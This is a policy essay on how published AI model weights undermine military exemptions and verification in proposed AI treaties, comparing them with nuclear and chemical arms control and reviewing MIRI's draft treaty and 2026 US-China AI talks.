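The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. The state has to tell the agency how much it has withdrawn, so the agency still knows how much material is outside safeguards. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Australia began negotiating an arrangement of this kind in 2023.

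### The defense exclusions in two AI agreements

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes national defense from the convention. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law.

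The military exemption in the EU's AI Act covers only systems that are "exclusively" for military purposes, so a product sold for both civilian and military purposes is still covered by the Act.

Neither agreement has anything like the quantity test for chemicals, so an outsider cannot measure whether an excluded system is really military. This is not a serious defect in these agreements, which were never meant to limit armed forces, but it would be if negotiators copied the exclusion into a treaty meant to limit them.

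### What weights lack

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear arms control depends on physical measurements that each side's experts can check for themselves. Its example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked alike from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the closed canister. No instrument can tell a hospital's copy of a model from an army's in this way.

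| | Toxic chemicals | Nuclear material | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does giving it away leave the giver with less? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the amount suggest the purpose? | Often | Often | No, one copy serves any purpose |
| Does military conversion need special facilities? | Often | Yes | No, one chip can be enough |
| Can inspectors confirm that the owner has given it up? | Yes, for declared stocks | Yes, for declared stocks | No, the owner can keep or download another copy |

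The IAEA's accounting method would not detect a laboratory giving its model to an army. The laboratory still has the model afterwards, so the formula for missing material gives zero. Disarmament would also be hard to confirm. Inspectors have verified the destruction of most of the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that states have declared, but an officer who deletes a public model in front of an inspector can download it again later.

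AI chips are much more like uranium than model weights are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that advanced chips and nuclear material are both countable and expensive, and come from a few suppliers. A chip can also be in only one data center at a time. Several proposals for AI treaties therefore rely on counting chips and trying to infer from them what people are training.

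### A model clause and a downloaded model

A treaty that regulates civilian AI and exempts military AI might read as follows:

1. Each state shall ensure that developers test general-purpose AI models for serious risks before release, and that organizations using these models keep records and report serious accidents.
2. This treaty does not apply to AI systems with an exclusively military purpose.

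The wording is invented, but its second paragraph works like the exclusion in the AI Act. Suppose states A and B have both ratified the treaty. A company in A trains a language model, tests it properly and publishes the weights. B's army downloads the model, fine-tunes it on military manuals and runs it on an isolated network.

| Stage | Duty | Who could be in breach | Who could know |
|---|---|---|---|
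| The company trains and tests the model | Test for serious risks | A, if it lets the company skip the tests | A's regulator, and later anyone who repeats the tests |
| The company publishes the weights | None, once the tests are done | Nobody | Everyone |
| B's army downloads them | None | Nobody | Perhaps the website, if the army uses a recognizable account |
| The army fine-tunes the model | None, because the purpose is military | Nobody | The army and its contractors |
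| The army runs it offline | None | Nobody | The army and its contractors |
| The model contributes to a serious accident | None | Nobody | The army, and perhaps the victims, who may not know that AI was involved |

Only states can breach a treaty, so a company that skipped the tests would break A's own law, and A would be responsible internationally. In this case the company followed the rules and the army had no duties, so nobody broke a rule even though B now has a military system built on a regulated civilian model.

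Open weights extend the exemption to adapted copies of any published model. Otherwise, it would mostly cover systems that B built itself or bought from willing suppliers.

Negotiators could try to close the gap by making A responsible for who receives the model. Requiring A to keep its companies' models away from foreign armies would amount to a ban on open release, because nobody can screen everyone who downloads a file or passes it on. If A only has to stop the transfers it knows about, it will almost never be in breach. Meta, for example, seems to have learned about ChatBIT only when journalists asked.

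The word "exclusively" would not help much either. Suppose B's army uses the model to plan operations and to schedule appointments at a hospital that treats civilians. The model then has a mixed purpose, and the duty to keep records arguably applies. The army can avoid this by making a second copy and declaring the first one military, which takes only some disk space. By contrast, a state that wanted separate civilian and military stocks of plutonium would have to produce more plutonium.

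A contractor can do the same with products. If it sells one adapted model to both the army and shipping companies, the treaty covers that model, but the exemption probably applies if it sells the army a separate version under a different name. B's regulator could inspect the contractor and compare the two versions, but a government that wants the military version has little reason to send the regulator.

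### A military model that becomes civilian

The exemption also causes problems when a model moves from military to civilian use. Suppose B's defense ministry pays a laboratory to train a model from scratch. Because the purpose is exclusively military, the laboratory does not have to test the model. Two years later, the ministry allows the laboratory to publish the weights for civilian use.

The exemption no longer applies at that point, and the laboratory has to test the model before releasing it. If the laboratory does not, B is in breach. Open release helps here because foreign researchers can download the model and run the tests themselves, which they could not do if B kept it on its own servers.

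Compliance with some duties, however, must be checked before release. If the treaty also required developers to stop training when a model showed dangerous abilities, a test two years later would come too late. Outsiders might not find out that the ministry had paid for the work, because the laboratory could present the model as a civilian project. Provenance tests link a model to a known base model, and a model trained from scratch has none.

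A developer that found the civilian duties expensive could exploit a military exemption by taking a small defense contract, training its model under the exemption and releasing a civilian version later. Nuclear safeguards resume when material returns to peaceful use, and a similar rule for AI would partly solve the problem. But the treaty would also have to make military developers test models and keep records during training, in case they later release the models, and this would remove part of the exemption.

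### Exempting an army and banning an act

A use-based treaty rule depends on what people do with an AI system. It can exempt military AI from the treaty's duties, or it can impose a duty on armies, such as not leaving the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI.

Open release makes the first kind of rule ineffective, because an army can move any published model into the exempt category by downloading it. It does not change the second kind. If B connects an AI system to its missiles and lets the system decide when to fire, B is in breach whether the model came from Meta, Alibaba or its own military academy. Similarly, a state that fills shells with chlorine breaches the Chemical Weapons Convention even if it bought the chlorine from a waterworks supplier.

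In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is a political statement with no means of verification. Scher and colleagues suggest building on it with a joint declaration that lists other prohibited purposes. The two countries would also promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

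Published weights matter less for the nuclear rule than for the cyber rule. A nuclear launch requires warheads, missiles and a chain of command, which only nine states have. A cyberattack on a power grid requires much less, and a capable open model could make one possible for many more groups. The victim may also be unable to tell a government's attack from a criminal's. A ban is therefore more promising when the banned act requires something scarce besides the model.

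A ban on an act can still be hard to check. The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not other lasers. Widespread use of the banned weapons would leave blinded soldiers as evidence, whereas a state that gave an AI system control of its missiles might leave no evidence until they were launched. That state's own fear of an accident may be a better safeguard than inspection by other countries.

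A ban on AI decisions would permit a model to interpret radar data, report an incoming attack and recommend a launch to a president with six minutes to respond, because a person would still make the decision. A stricter rule might require that the president also receive a warning from a system that does not depend on the model. General He Lei's appeal to restrict the application of AI in warfare could lead to rules like this, but it would need to specify which acts to restrict.

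### Duties at training

A treaty line based on development avoids the question of use because it applies when someone trains a model. The most detailed published example is the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the purpose of the draft's fifteen articles as reducing the risk of extinction. The draft is not intended to limit armies, but it shows what a treaty without a civilian-military line could look like.

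The draft sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs below 10²² need no approval. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and runs above 10²⁴ are forbidden. For models that exist when the treaty takes effect, further training above 10²³ is also forbidden. The limits would treat some familiar models very differently:

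| Training run | Operations | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the scale of ChatBIT | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | No approval needed |
| The first Llama, 13 billion weights | 7.8 × 10²² | Approval needed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| The largest Llama 3.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden |

Inspectors would have seen the training of Llama but not its conversion into ChatBIT, which probably took about 2,500 times less computation than the lowest threshold. Scher and colleagues accept this, writing that it is feasible to prevent large modifications of released weights but not to keep people from using them.

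To enforce the limits, the draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. The PLA laboratory that wanted to run DeepSeek and Qwen in May 2025 asked for exactly 16 H100s, which would have fallen just outside this rule. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The laboratory could therefore train a downloaded model for military use for a week without having to tell anyone. Training it for longer would break the treaty, but the laboratory could do so and hope that nobody noticed.

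These limits also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²² after three years, and 16 chips could train it in roughly a month. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is controversial.

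Another proposal would regulate the weights themselves. Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, want arms control to shift from hardware to model weights and records of how developers trained them. They score a model's risk as

R = α log₁₀(C) + βD + γA

where C appears to be the amount of computation, D the sensitivity of the data and A the system's independence from human control. The other letters set the weight of each term. Military fine-tuning on the scale of ChatBIT would raise log₁₀(C) by only about 0.00002. The difference between the civilian and the military model would have to show up in D and A, and an inspector could learn those only from the army.

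Published weights also make it easier to leave a treaty. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes as perhaps the closest precedent, ran for 15 years and let a state withdraw with six months' notice. Under MIRI's draft, which has no end date, a state that withdraws must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. But it cannot give back the models it has downloaded, and it could still run many of them on the smaller machines it kept.

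The draft's main drawback for military AI is that it regulates how people make models but contains little about how they use them. An army could take a model that American and Chinese inspectors had approved, use it to choose targets, and still comply fully.

### Tests before release

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by ability than by computation, but note that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. A treaty could instead require tests between training and release. Their draft treaty lets an international technical body test models that developers train within the limits. A stricter treaty could ban the release of any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, for example.

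Release is a sensible point for a check because it is the developer's last chance to keep the model private. But testers have to consider what users could add later. Fine-tuning on a few thousand specialized papers may improve a model that is weak in virology, so a fair test would include some fine-tuning.

Testing models for dangerous abilities can help with a few extreme dangers, but it would not separate civilian from military use or keep ordinary models away from armies. The 13-billion-parameter Llama would have passed any reasonable test of this kind. It was useful to the ChatBIT team because it could answer questions about a text, an ability an insurance company also wants. A test strict enough to fail a model for that ability would fail every useful language model.

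### What defenders of open release can reply

The best argument for open release is that a treaty should hold the user responsible. People don't blame a chemical company when an army fills shells with a common industrial product. Clegg made a similar argument for Llama when he wrote that countries are responsible for using AI ethically and lawfully. If a treaty bans the dangerous act, developers can publish models, and hospitals and universities can keep using them.

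This argument is convincing for models whose military uses are mostly translation and paperwork. It is weaker for a model that could help a small group cause a disaster, because punishing the user afterwards would not undo the harm. Chemical companies also have some duties. For example, those that make more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, which was once used as a poison gas and is now used to make plastics, must declare their plants.

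*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises a separate objection, arguing that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect. It warns that without shared institutions, poorer countries could end up with monitoring technology they can use but not govern. MIRI's draft gives those countries reason to worry. Its governing council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and inspectors from both would have to approve medium-sized training runs anywhere in the coalition. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without those two countries, and the council could admit others later. A country with no large AI company might still prefer a model it can download and keep.

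*The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the IAEA as a more inclusive example, but concedes that such agreements are hard to enforce when major powers are on bad terms, and that AI develops faster than diplomacy. An international agency would give more countries a say but have the same trouble finding a model on an isolated network.

### Duties on the state that deploys the system

A treaty could also place duties directly on the state whose army uses a system. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already does this for weapons. It requires states to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be illegal, however the army obtained it. A chatbot that summarizes foreign news probably does not count as a weapon, though. China has joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

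A new treaty could extend the duty to AI systems that support decisions about force. B would then have to test the downloaded model after fine-tuning, name a responsible officer and keep records, and would breach the treaty if it didn't. This would place responsibility on the party that chose the military use, but outsiders would still have difficulty finding out about a breach.

RSIS proposes both voluntary transparency about state AI projects and early warning systems for suspicious military uses of open models. It would develop these through REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI, because it doubts that states could fully enforce a binding global agreement. Voluntary disclosure could build some trust, but an early warning system would have trouble detecting fine-tuning on one chip, which leaves few signs. China also declined to endorse the nonbinding guidelines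 that about 60 countries supported at the 2024 summit in Seoul.

United Nations work on military AI is at an early stage. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that in 2025 the secretary-general published a first report on the subject and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. Talks on autonomous weapons, which have gone on for years in Geneva, expanded to New York.

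### Removing the exemption

MIRI's draft has no military exemption. Military data centers would be subject to the same training limits as civilian ones, so developers would have no incentive to call a project military to escape the limits. Inspectors could rely more on automated equipment at military sites and make fewer visits in person, though Scher and colleagues admit that this different treatment might seem unfair.

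They also argue that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing model is doing something dangerous. A large training run needs thousands of chips working together, and inspectors can look for those chips without learning what the model is for. This is a good reason to drop the exemption for large training runs. But looking for large groups of chips does not help inspectors check how a downloaded model is used, because running one may take only a laptop.

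A more basic weakness is that the draft requires every member of the governing council to consent to a surprise inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. To partly make up for the veto, Scher and colleagues propose protection and asylum for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of information about a small project on an isolated network.

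Defenders of military exemptions would say that major powers will not sign a treaty that opens their military networks to foreigners. The Council of Europe's convention can protect people from unfair treatment by AI systems, and it is not worth losing that protection in a dispute about missiles. Even with an exemption, the laws of war still apply to armies. Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, because it makes it harder for an enemy to learn which open model to search for weaknesses.

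These are good reasons to keep armies out of a treaty on civil rights, but such a treaty should not count as a limit on military AI. A narrower exemption could address many of the same concerns by excusing armies from publishing records and admitting foreign inspectors, while still requiring them to test their systems and make someone answerable for the results. Other states could not confirm that an army had complied, but its own government and courts might, and an officer who wanted to object could cite the rule.

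### What the United States and China are discussing

The United States and China are not negotiating anything as ambitious as MIRI's draft. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Donald Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries.

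The two governments used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council on an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term AI and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, whereas MIRI uses it for a future system that far surpasses people. The difference hardly matters in an announcement, but a treaty would need to define the term. A rule on "superintelligence" in MIRI's sense would not cover Llama or any other model the PLA is known to have adapted.

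On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the next meeting, due during a summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Discussing testing could lead to capability tests, while discussing human judgment, a subject close to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, could lead to a ban on particular acts. Both are more promising than a general line between civilian and military AI. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

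The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, although EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its models. With open weights, it is not obvious which side a model belongs to. If an American company fine-tunes Qwen and the result causes an accident, Alibaba may know about a flaw in the base model, but only the American company knows what happened. If the user is an army on an isolated network, the two governments may not hear of the accident unless that army reports it.
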